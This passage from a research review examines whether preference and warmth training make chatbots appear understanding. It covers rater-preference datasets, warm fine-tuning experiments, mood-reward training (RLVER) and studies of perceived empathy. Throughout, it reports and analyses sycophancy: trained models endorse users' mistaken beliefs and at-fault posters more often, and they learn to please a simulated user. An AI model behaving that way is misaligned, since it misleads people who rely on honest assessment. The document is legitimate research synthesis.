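Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a false belief. In the worked example with equal rewards, the corresponding penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of the reflective replies and keeps their share at 40% at any β.

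However, a flat penalty on reflecting feelings would suppress correct readings as well as wrong ones. The sycophancy penalty avoids this problem by applying only where the user's belief is false. An equivalent penalty here would apply only where the chatbot has misread the person. To use it, developers would have to know what the person meant, which would require something like the slip of paper.

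### Raters' choices in existing datasets

All of this assumes that raters prefer replies that sound understanding. Researchers have studied what raters prefer by labelling the traits of paired replies and checking which traits are more common in the replies raters chose.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested which traits predict the reply that raters prefer. They used 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful. The researchers then estimated how much each trait changed a reply's chance of winning when the other traits were equal. No single trait changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best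 predictors of a win, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

This result comes from models that developers have long since replaced. It is also evidence about agreement rather than perceived understanding.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, a study they have since revised, tested 40 traits on newer data. They sampled 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The conversations date from June to August 2024. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which reply showed more of each trait, and the researchers compared its answers with the votes. They report a *strength* for each trait, which works out as

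strength = (2a − 1) × s

where s is the share of comparisons in which the trait applies, and a is how often voters then chose the reply with more of it. A strength of 0 means that the trait says nothing about the votes.

Voters most rewarded structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11), giving more examples (0.10) and making confident statements (0.10). They mildly penalised replies that ended with a follow-up question (−0.03) or admitted limitations or uncertainty (−0.05), and penalised conciseness the most (−0.09).

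Formatting differed in 7,082 of the 10,000 comparisons, so a strength of 0.17 means that voters chose the more structured reply about 62% of the time in those comparisons. The worked example gave reflective replies the same advantage, which amounts to assuming that raters care as much about sounding understanding as these voters cared about headings and lists. That probably overstates how much raters care about it in an average conversation.

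"Has a friendlier tone" and "is more empathetic to the user" were both among the 40 traits. Neither was among the five most rewarded or the five most penalised, so the strength of each must lie between −0.03 and 0.10. That rules out a large overall effect, but not a large effect in the conversations where empathy matters, because strength shrinks when a trait seldom applies. For instance, one reply was more offensive than the other in only 70 comparisons. Voters chose the more offensive one 87% of the time, yet the trait's strength was just 0.005. Similarly, a strong preference for empathy among visitors who wrote about something personal could barely raise the trait's overall strength if they were only a small share of all visitors.

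Findeis and colleagues also analysed PRISM, about 8,000 conversations on controversial or value-laden topics. These conversations are closer to personal advice than most Arena prompts are. There too, raters preferred longer, more confident and more factually correct replies. But they also preferred more polite and less casual language, which gives little reason to think they wanted a chatbot to talk like a close friend, although polite replies can still be kind.

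Labels for tone deserve some caution. When two of the authors labelled 101 comparisons, they agreed little better than chance on whether politeness was relevant to a pair. Labels from different models can also conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies as more polite than GPT-4o's (strength 0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as less polite (−0.22). The finding on factual correctness is also shaky, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human labellers picked the same reply only 64% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for correct replies could be a preference for replies that look correct.

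There are other signs that tone affects Arena votes. In April 2025, Meta had an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site. Findeis and colleagues found it more enthusiastic than the publicly released version in almost every pair of responses they examined, with a strength of 0.95, though this comparison doesn't measure what voters preferred. The same month, the Arena's operators introduced "sentiment control" to separate the sentiment of replies from their substance in the rankings, evidently because they thought tone was distorting the results. But sentiment is a poor proxy for perceived understanding, since a cheerful reply to the woman's message would probably seem oblivious.

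### Traits that researchers did not choose in advance

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets automatically for ways in which paired replies differ, which can reveal preferences that a list of traits chosen in advance would miss. They trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with a handful of features, and had GPT-5 put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, after allowing for length. The data are more relevant to personal conversations because the study left out questions with an objectively correct answer.

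| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
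| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |

The preference for direct advice over clarifying questions is the closest real counterpart to the worked example, but it is weaker. If direct advice wins 57% of comparisons, which is a generous estimate, that advantage would raise its share of replies from 40% to 47% at β = 1 and to 67% at β = 4. The clarifying questions may also have been poor. In a second run of the analysis, the matching feature grouped asking for clarification with expressing confusion, so raters may partly have been marking down replies that seemed confused. A good question about what the woman wants to do next could have fared better.

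The Reddit result may not apply to chatbots, although it looks like the best support for the idea that people reward sympathy over substance. Reddit users were voting on each other's comments in public threads, and an anecdote from someone who has been through the same thing provides a kind of evidence that a chatbot's encouragement does not. The votes also came largely from onlookers, who may have enjoyed a comment that did little for the person who asked.

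Community Alignment is more informative about chatbots. In this dataset, people compared several replies from a single model during conversations about values. A reply's focus on personal emotions, empathy and psychological well-being had almost no effect on whether people chose it, with a typical increase multiplying its odds of winning by about 0.98. This was also one of the features on which individual raters differed least, so the average does not seem to hide large groups with opposite preferences. But many of the conversations were about matters such as planning a trip, where most people don't particularly want empathy.

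Preferences also differed between datasets. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, but among PRISM raters that tone had the largest negative effect in the comparison. Reddit users preferred replies with a critical stance, while Community Alignment raters did not. Developers often mix several such datasets, so the tone that training encourages may depend as much on the mixture as on general human taste.

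Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. If both replies in every pair sound equally understanding, the choices can't show whether raters value that quality. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point in their theory, where only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds. Even a large dataset would therefore teach a reward model little about the choice between reflecting a feeling and asking about it if few of its pairs compared the two.

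Movva and colleagues analyse replies without the messages they answer, so their method can detect that a reply talks about shame, but not whether the person was ashamed. On HH-RLHF, their features captured only about 30% of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved. Much of what drove raters' choices there therefore remains unexplained, and some of it may be actual understanding. One of the most consistent findings across the datasets was that raters preferred direct, on-topic replies, by 36 percentage points in Community Alignment. Staying on topic is a basic form of understanding that any rater can check.

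### How far the data support the common claim

In several datasets, raters favoured replies that agreed with the user, sounded confident and answered directly instead of asking questions. Each of these could make someone feel understood even if the chatbot hadn't understood them. But researchers didn't ask the raters whether a reply seemed to understand the person, so the data don't directly show that feedback rewards chatbots for seeming to understand, as people often say. Where researchers measured the nearest traits, such as empathy and friendliness, the effects were small or at most moderate, and formatting, length and relevance mattered more.

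The evidence is weakest for conversations in which people are upset, which are the ones the claim is usually about. Most of the data come from general requests, so a preference that appears only in those conversations would barely affect the averages. Better evidence would come from having people write down what they meant by a personal message, then rate pairs of replies that differ only in whether they reflect a feeling or ask about it.

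These findings are also correlations, so they can't show that voters were looking for confidence. Voters may choose confident replies because those replies are more often right, and they may pass over replies that ask clarifying questions because the other reply already contained what they needed.

A correlation may be enough to predict the effects of training, though, because the result that Shapira and colleagues derived depends on covariance, not on raters' motives. If empathic replies tend to be longer, and raters like length but don't care about empathy, training will still make empathic replies more common. Estimates that hold length or other traits constant, like those of Sharma and colleagues and of Movva and colleagues, leave out this indirect effect, so they are better for finding out what raters care about than for predicting how a chatbot will change.

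### The strained-rater hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label replies under sustained stress may come to prefer different replies than they would when rested. They propose looking for an intense style of emotional response, with early and strong validation, in chatbots trained on these preferences. The stress could come from the conversations raters are comparing or from other work, since the same contractors may also label violent or abusive material.

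This differs from sycophancy, because a strained rater might favour a validating reply even if it endorsed none of the user's beliefs. It also differs from ordinary noise, because random errors largely cancel out in a big dataset but errors that lean the same way remain. Suppose that rested raters pick the validating reply 50% of the time and strained raters 62%, and that each group supplies half of the labels. The reward model then learns a preference of 56%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes that estimate more precise.

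Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's mathematics is sound, but their premise is untested. They present a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Little of it concerns people who rank replies, especially in supportive conversations. The obvious test would compare the same rater's choices before and after a spell of distressing work. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify raters and usually don't record what a rater had been working on. Finding a chatbot that validates people quickly and intensely would not confirm the hypothesis either, because rested raters might like that style too.

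## Experiments that train models for warmth or user approval

Several groups have trained chatbots for warmth or user approval and compared them with the original models. Their results are better evidence of what this training causes than correlations in preference data, which record what raters chose.

### Training on warm rewrites

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The five models then learned to imitate the rewrites.

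To check that the training had worked, the researchers used an automatic score that compares how likely a reply is to follow "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". The score rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the versions of the models from the end of the second pass. Human raters also rated the trained models as warmer than the originals.

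They then gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models had higher error rates on all four, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9). The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

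Some versions of the questions came with a personal remark or a mistaken belief ("I think the answer is London").

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
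| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the rise with sadness is large enough to take seriously. The result for mistaken beliefs shows that warm training increased sycophancy. Sycophancy can't explain all the errors, though, because in the same analysis the warm models were 6.8 points worse even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion and so gave them nothing to agree with.

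None of these tests measures understanding, because a model can get a capital city wrong and still correctly identify why the user is sad. However, Ibrahim and colleagues report early signs that warm models also side with users too readily in personal advice, which is closer to the case of the woman who hung up on her sister.

Several checks make it less likely that the training simply damaged the models overall. On standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but the average rise in errors fell only to 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

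In the most important check, the training was repeated on Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o with direct, concise and emotionally neutral ("cold") rewrites of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

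The warmth training was all *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, rather than feedback training. Nobody compared replies and no reward model scored them, so the experiment can't show that raters' preferences make chatbots less accurate. It suggests that if those preferences did make a chatbot warmer, it could also make more errors and agree with users more, but the preference data give only weak evidence that they have this warming effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may link warmth with error because people often soften the truth to be kind, or because earlier preference training rewarded harmony over correctness, but they did not test either explanation.

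### Was it the warmth or the fine-tuning?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) attribute these declines to the training data. The training chats, from ShareGPT, are long and meandering, while the tests are mostly short questions with definite answers. A model trained on the chats may get worse at the questions regardless of the chats' tone, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

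To test this, they rebuilt the ShareGPT data at about ten times the size and trained three models of roughly 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen3 8B. They trained each model separately on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone matched the question. The matched tone was direct for factual questions, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for matters such as medicine and law, and warm for personal troubles. The changes below are averages across the three models.

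| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −13 | −8 | −6 |
| Common misconceptions | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| Trivia | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| Medical questions | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| Honesty under pressure | −3 | +5 | +20 |

*Change in score from the untrained model, in percentage points.*

On average, training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm rewrites, and more in mathematics, but the effects varied widely between models. In mathematics, the DeepSeek model lost 23 points with the warm rewrites, while Llama gained 2.

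The matched tone had the smallest losses on three of the first four tests and did much better on honesty, which the researchers measured by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. But it lowered empathy, which warm training was meant to increase. An automated judge rated the empathy of the models' answers to counselling questions on a five-point scale. Warm training raised this score by 0.60 on average, and the matched tone lowered it by 0.38.

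Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. With these data, most of the losses shrank to a few points or disappeared, for both uniformly warm replies and replies with a matched tone. This supports their argument about distribution shift, although training on medical and mathematics questions would be expected to protect performance on such questions.

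One result from the smaller training set counts against the argument. Training on uniformly warm replies reduced honesty under pressure by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models, while training on replies with a matched tone changed it by −8, +20 and −6 points. Both sets of replies answered the same questions, so a mismatch between the training data and the test can't explain the difference. However, the matched replies included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which may have helped more than the absence of warmth.

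### What the cold-tone control rules out

Shi and colleagues do not discuss the cold rewrites. If training on ShareGPT chats were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should also have become less accurate, but on the whole they didn't. The objection therefore fails as a general explanation for the errors in Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which Ibrahim and colleagues trained with the same settings on warm and cold replies. GPT-4o provides weaker evidence because they used a lower learning rate for its cold training, so its cold version may have changed less.

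It is also hard to see why general damage from fine-tuning would do more harm when a user's personal remarks express sadness and less when they express deference. But when Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to their own questions, the models they had trained on warm replies from the smaller dataset lost only slightly more accuracy than the original models. The effect of personal remarks therefore needs to be replicated.

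The objection is more plausible for small models. Ibrahim and colleagues did not run the cold control on Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small, and Llama 3.1 8B was the only model whose general knowledge suffered. All three of Shi and colleagues' models were about that size. Shi and colleagues also trained on far more conversations at twice the learning rate, which makes general damage more likely.

Neither study has quite the right comparison. Training on concise, direct replies may make a model more accurate, as it apparently did for Llama 3.1 70B, and that could hide some damage from the fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues used unedited replies from ChatGPT, written in 2023 or earlier, but a later model rewrote them for the warm version, so the two sets differ in which model wrote them as well as in tone. Learning to imitate an older chatbot could make a newer model worse, and better writing in the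 warm set could hide harm caused by warmth.

The tests differed as well. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers, in which a model can soften a correction or go along with a mistake. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for the misconceptions and the medical questions. On their sycophancy test, models without warm training already took the user's side about 94–96% of the time, so warm training could hardly increase that rate.

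Instructing a model to be warm avoids the problem of fine-tuning because it leaves the model unchanged. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's score in school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as its instructions became warmer. The warmest instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 39% to 65% in mathematics but lowered it from 43% to 22% in medical reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that warm instructions reduced accuracy, but less than warm training did and less consistently. A warm style can therefore lower accuracy without any distribution shift, though its effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

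A better experiment would have one model rewrite the same replies in warm, neutral and cold versions, with people checking that the facts still match. Researchers would train small and large models on each version, using the same settings and several random seeds. They would then ask free-text questions with and without a sad remark or a mistaken belief. If warmth causes the mistakes, the warm models should make more of them than the neutral ones at every size. All the versions should do worse than the original model by about the same amount if the cause is fine-tuning itself. Both could contribute, especially in small models.

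The cold control is the best evidence so far, and it suggests that warmth itself worsens performance in at least some larger models. It is still unclear how much of the performance loss in small models comes from warmth.

### Rewarding a better mood

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to feedback training because the model learns from a reward. An automated judge rewarded Qwen 2.5 7B mainly for empathic replies. In a single run, the model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 percentage points. The experiment was small, but the model did not learn a warm style from example replies.

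In *RLVER*, the reward is the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation. Before the conversation starts, the simulation gives each user a personality, a situation, a goal and a hidden intention. The goal and hidden intention determine what the user needs, but the chatbot is rewarded for recognising that need only if doing so improves the user's mood.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 of these scenarios, with up to ten turns in each conversation. They instructed the model to improve its "friend's mood" or to bring the two of them closer. The model's score on a benchmark of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 for the version that wrote out private reasoning before each reply, and to 61.7 for the version that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. Scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions changed little.

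The benchmark and the training use the same simulator, run on the same underlying model, so a score of 79.2 mainly shows that the chatbot learned to please that simulator. After training, its replies contained more praise and more attempts at deeper empathy, but advice stayed rare. An automated judge also found that the trained models identified users' unmet needs better than the original model. The training may therefore have somewhat improved actual understanding, but nobody checked this with real people.

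Training worked less well when the simulated users were more reserved about their feelings. In that variation on the experiment, the trained model reached only 66.4 with private reasoning and 19.8 without it. Real people often don't spell out what they need either, which gives some reason to doubt that training would work as well with them. But the reserved users also responded well to fewer of the chatbot's approaches, so their reserve may not fully explain the lower scores.

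### When some users want to hear that they are right

The chatbot's behaviour also depends on what the simulated users want. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, point out that 24.6% of the users in RLVER privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They retrained Qwen 2.5 7B with the share of such users set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%, without showing the chatbot what any particular user wanted.

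The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models labelled the replies, and their labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 150. Warm replies that also named a fault rarely counted as endorsements, so the measure separates endorsement from warmth.

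The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, and training it without any validation-seeking users barely changed this figure. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seeking users, endorsement rose by 3.1 percentage points according to one of the language models and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty barely helped. Some posts ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 11 points when the post included this request and 13 when it didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance.

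Zhang and colleagues tested two other explanations. Models trained on more validation-seekers also moved further from the original model, but the effect remained when the researchers compared models that had moved equally far. It also remained when they replaced the mood reward with a rating of the whole conversation by a language model that did not know the user's goal. With this rating, raising the share of validation-seekers in training from zero to 50% increased endorsement by 13 points for posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17 under the mood reward. The rating wasn't fully independent of users' wishes because it could take their reactions into account.

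The likely explanation is that the chatbot couldn't distinguish users who wanted validation from those who didn't. Predictions of this from a user's opening message were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A chatbot that can't distinguish between users learns whatever earns the best reward on average, as one would expect from the theory of Shapira and colleagues. During training, its rate of endorsing users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation rose from 71% to 92%. The woman who is ashamed of hanging up on her sister would therefore get a reply shaped partly by what other users wanted to hear.

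When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model had. Its endorsements still did not track actual fault any more closely than before. A chatbot can therefore be sycophantic because it correctly judges what someone wants to hear.

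### Discrimination and criterion

A chatbot may endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at telling them from the others, or because it still tells them apart but endorses everyone more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations using *signal-detection theory*, which treats each post as giving the chatbot some amount of evidence that the poster is in the right. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for posters who are not at fault and another for those who are. The chatbot endorses a poster when the evidence passes a threshold.

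*Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The *criterion*, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. A positive criterion means that the chatbot is reluctant to endorse, and a negative one means that it endorses readily. Both follow from two endorsement rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the chatbot endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and higher proportions give higher values.

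The original model endorsed 61% of the not-at-fault posters and 34% of the at-fault ones. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41,

d′ = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69

c = −(0.28 − 0.41) / 2 ≈ 0.07

A d′ of zero would mean that endorsement was unrelated to fault. A value of 0.69 is modest. Given one at-fault post and one not-at-fault post, the not-at-fault post would provide the stronger evidence for endorsing about seven times in ten. The criterion is close to zero, so the original model had only a very slight bias against endorsing.

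With labels from one of the two labelling models, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. The second row below shows the original model with those changes applied. The third row shows what would have happened if only at-fault endorsement had risen, by the same amount.

| | Not at fault, endorsed | At fault, endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
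| Original model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Estimate with 50% validation-seekers | 79% | 49% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| If discrimination had been lost | 61% | 49% | 0.30 | −0.13 |

The training therefore made the chatbot more willing to endorse posters in both groups, without making it worse at telling the groups apart. Overall accuracy would hide the problem. If a correct reply is one that endorses a not-at-fault poster or declines to endorse an at-fault one, then with equal numbers of each, the original model is correct 63.5% of the time and the estimated one 65%. Compared with the original, the estimated model endorses more posters who were not at fault, but also many more who were at fault.

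Teaching the chatbot to recognise fault would therefore not address the lower bar. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users or adding some who reward being challenged. They also tried penalising endorsement in the reward, but the results varied too much between training runs for them to recommend it.

### Tests that missed the change

Existing tests did not detect the shift. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the original model scored 50.3 and the trained models scored between 48 and 58, but their scores did not vary with the share of validation-seekers. On the sycophancy test by Sharma and colleagues, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original. The validation score on ELEPHANT, another benchmark, did not rise either, partly because it counts a warm reply as validating even when the reply points out the poster's fault.

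Zhang and colleagues also examined six models that other groups had trained for empathy and released publicly. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six models endorsed them more often than their base models did. Endorsement rose by 3 to 6 points for one of the RLVER models and from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. These comparisons can't isolate the cause because each group used its own data, reward and training method. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

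The controlled result comes mainly from one family of models, and a single model simulated the users and may reward endorsement more than real people would. In Llama 3.1 8B, training with 50% validation-seekers had a similar effect, but endorsement also rose by 6 points in one run without any. Results also varied between otherwise identical runs. With 24.6% validation-seekers, the share in RLVER, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one run and 6 in another. When a third, more lenient model did the labelling, endorsement rose by only about 1 point for each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers.

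The Reddit verdicts are also imperfect, because readers heard only one side of each story, but they are still a useful standard for comparing models that answer the same posts. The chatbot replied only to single messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have changed its answer after a few questions.

### Clarifying questions and checks of understanding

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models do three things that people do to establish that they understand each other: ask clarifying questions ("Did you mean…?"), ask follow-up questions to get more detail, and give short acknowledgements such as "I see."

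The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. They had a model write its own version of each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages so the researchers could compare how often humans and models used the three acts and whether they used them in the same places.

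In emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 11% of its messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters. It gave a bare acknowledgement in 1%, compared with 13% for the humans, and never asked a clarifying question, which the humans did in 3% of their messages. It usually went straight to comfort or advice without checking what the person meant.

To test whether preference training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations had no clear effect on the model's agreement with the human supporters about when to use the three acts. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Agreement fell for all three acts as this second stage progressed.

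Between the two stages, the share of Mistral's messages with a follow-up question fell from 20% to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The figures for clarifying questions are too small and uncertain to show a real increase, but this experiment doesn't support the claim that preference training makes models ask fewer of them.

A set of Llama 7B models trained on human preferences fits the claim better. Preference training reduced their use of the three acts by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the method, and their agreement with the human supporters by about 40%. Shaikh and colleagues found a possible cause in the data they used for Mistral, where 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Chatbot Arena voters likewise mildly disliked follow-up questions. These models are now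 several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge where appropriate, but this did not solve the problem. The model asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, well above the human rate. Its agreement with the human supporters on follow-up questions rose from 12 to 26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. On clarifying questions, agreement was slightly worse than chance. The human supporters were not an exact standard, because agreement between people doing the same task averaged only about 38.

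## Experiments that vary the reply or its stated source

These experiments change what a person reads, or what the person believes about who wrote it, without changing the model as training experiments do. They are good evidence of what makes people feel heard, but none tested a version of the model from before feedback training, so they can't show how much that training contributed.

### Separating the author from the label

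A chatbot's reply can disappoint because the words are poor or because the reader minds that a program wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) designed an experiment that separates these two causes.

The researchers asked online participants to describe aloud a complicated situation in their lives and to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt each of six emotions about it. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then wrote a reply. The researchers told the human writers to make the speaker feel understood and told Bing Chat to respond empathetically. They also matched the length of Bing Chat's replies to the median length of the human ones. The original participants then returned to read the reply to their own situation, which was labeled as written by either Bing Chat or another person. The label was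 false for about half of them.

*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, reruns the analysis on the study's public data from 455 people.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Bing Chat wrote the reply | The label named Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| The reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Felt connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

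*Difference in points from replies that a person wrote, or that the label attributed to a person.*

Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, but an AI label reduced this feeling. Both effects were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations for the author and 0.5 for the label. The label lowered the ratings by about the same amount whoever had written the reply.

When both labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Together they put Bing Chat about 0.1 points behind the human writers on feeling heard, with a margin of error of about 0.35. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* fairly describes the two as equivalent, though the data are also consistent with a modest human advantage.

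Bing Chat and the human writers also estimated how strongly each speaker felt the six emotions. Comparing these estimates with the speakers' own ratings measures actual understanding, because the speakers recorded their feelings before anyone wrote a reply. Yin and colleagues concluded that the AI was better at detecting emotions. The difference was small for happiness, where Bing Chat's estimates were off by an average of 0.86 points and the human writers' by 1.00, across 221 situations.

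A guesser can score well on this test by always giving the typical answer for a type of situation, without noticing anything particular about the speaker. The test also covered only six emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust), so it would have missed the shame of the woman who hung up on her sister. And a good estimate doesn't guarantee a good reply. Bing Chat told one participant, who was torn between repairing a truck and buying another, that both options had pros and cons. He knew an AI had written this, and his average rating for feeling heard was 3.8 out of 7.

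In a follow-up study, third-party raters judged the content of the replies. Bing Chat mostly offered emotional support and made fewer practical suggestions than the human writers. Yin and colleagues think this restraint helped people feel heard. It may also have left people who needed suggestions worse off, which ratings of feeling heard would not measure.

### Stronger human writers, judged by onlookers

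The human writers in that experiment were ordinary online participants, so a chatbot could beat them without being especially good. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) therefore looked for better writers. For their first two studies, ten online participants replied to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. Seven students and research assistants ranked the writers, and the researchers used replies from only the top five. For the last two studies, the writers were five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. A version of GPT-4 (*gpt-4-0125-preview*) wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all of them.

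Readers saw a human reply and a GPT-4 reply to the same account, rated the compassion of each from 1 to 5, and picked the better one.

| Study | Readers | Human writers | GPT-4's lead, authors hidden | GPT-4's lead, authors shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Best of ten participants | 0.58 | |
| 2 | 197 | Best of ten participants | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
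| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | | 0.50 |

*Lead in compassion rating, in points.*

GPT-4's lead in the first study was 0.73 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. In the second and third studies, showing readers who wrote each reply more than halved the lead but did not remove it. Readers picked GPT-4's reply over the selected participants' 68% of the time when they didn't know who wrote each one and 57% of the time when they did. They picked it over the crisis volunteers' 74% and 62% of the time, respectively.

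The label reduced the advantage less here than in the experiment with Bing Chat, where it eliminated it. One plausible reason is that these readers were judging replies to other people, so they could admire the wording without caring much who had been listening. They also read the two replies side by side, which makes differences in wording easier to notice.

In the fourth study, readers rated more specific qualities of the replies. GPT-4's lead was largest for caring (1.02 standard deviations), followed by validation (0.59) and understanding (0.51). Some of the lead in validation may have come from replies that agreed with the person, because the validation items covered agreement as well as acceptance of the person's feelings. The researchers had prepared the accounts as prompts, so readers had no record of what a real speaker had meant and could judge only how understanding a reply seemed.

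GPT-4's lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the first study, the lead was 0.85 points for bad experiences and 0.32 for good ones, and the other three studies showed the same pattern. Studies that use only upsetting situations will therefore tend to make chatbots look better than studies that also include happy ones.

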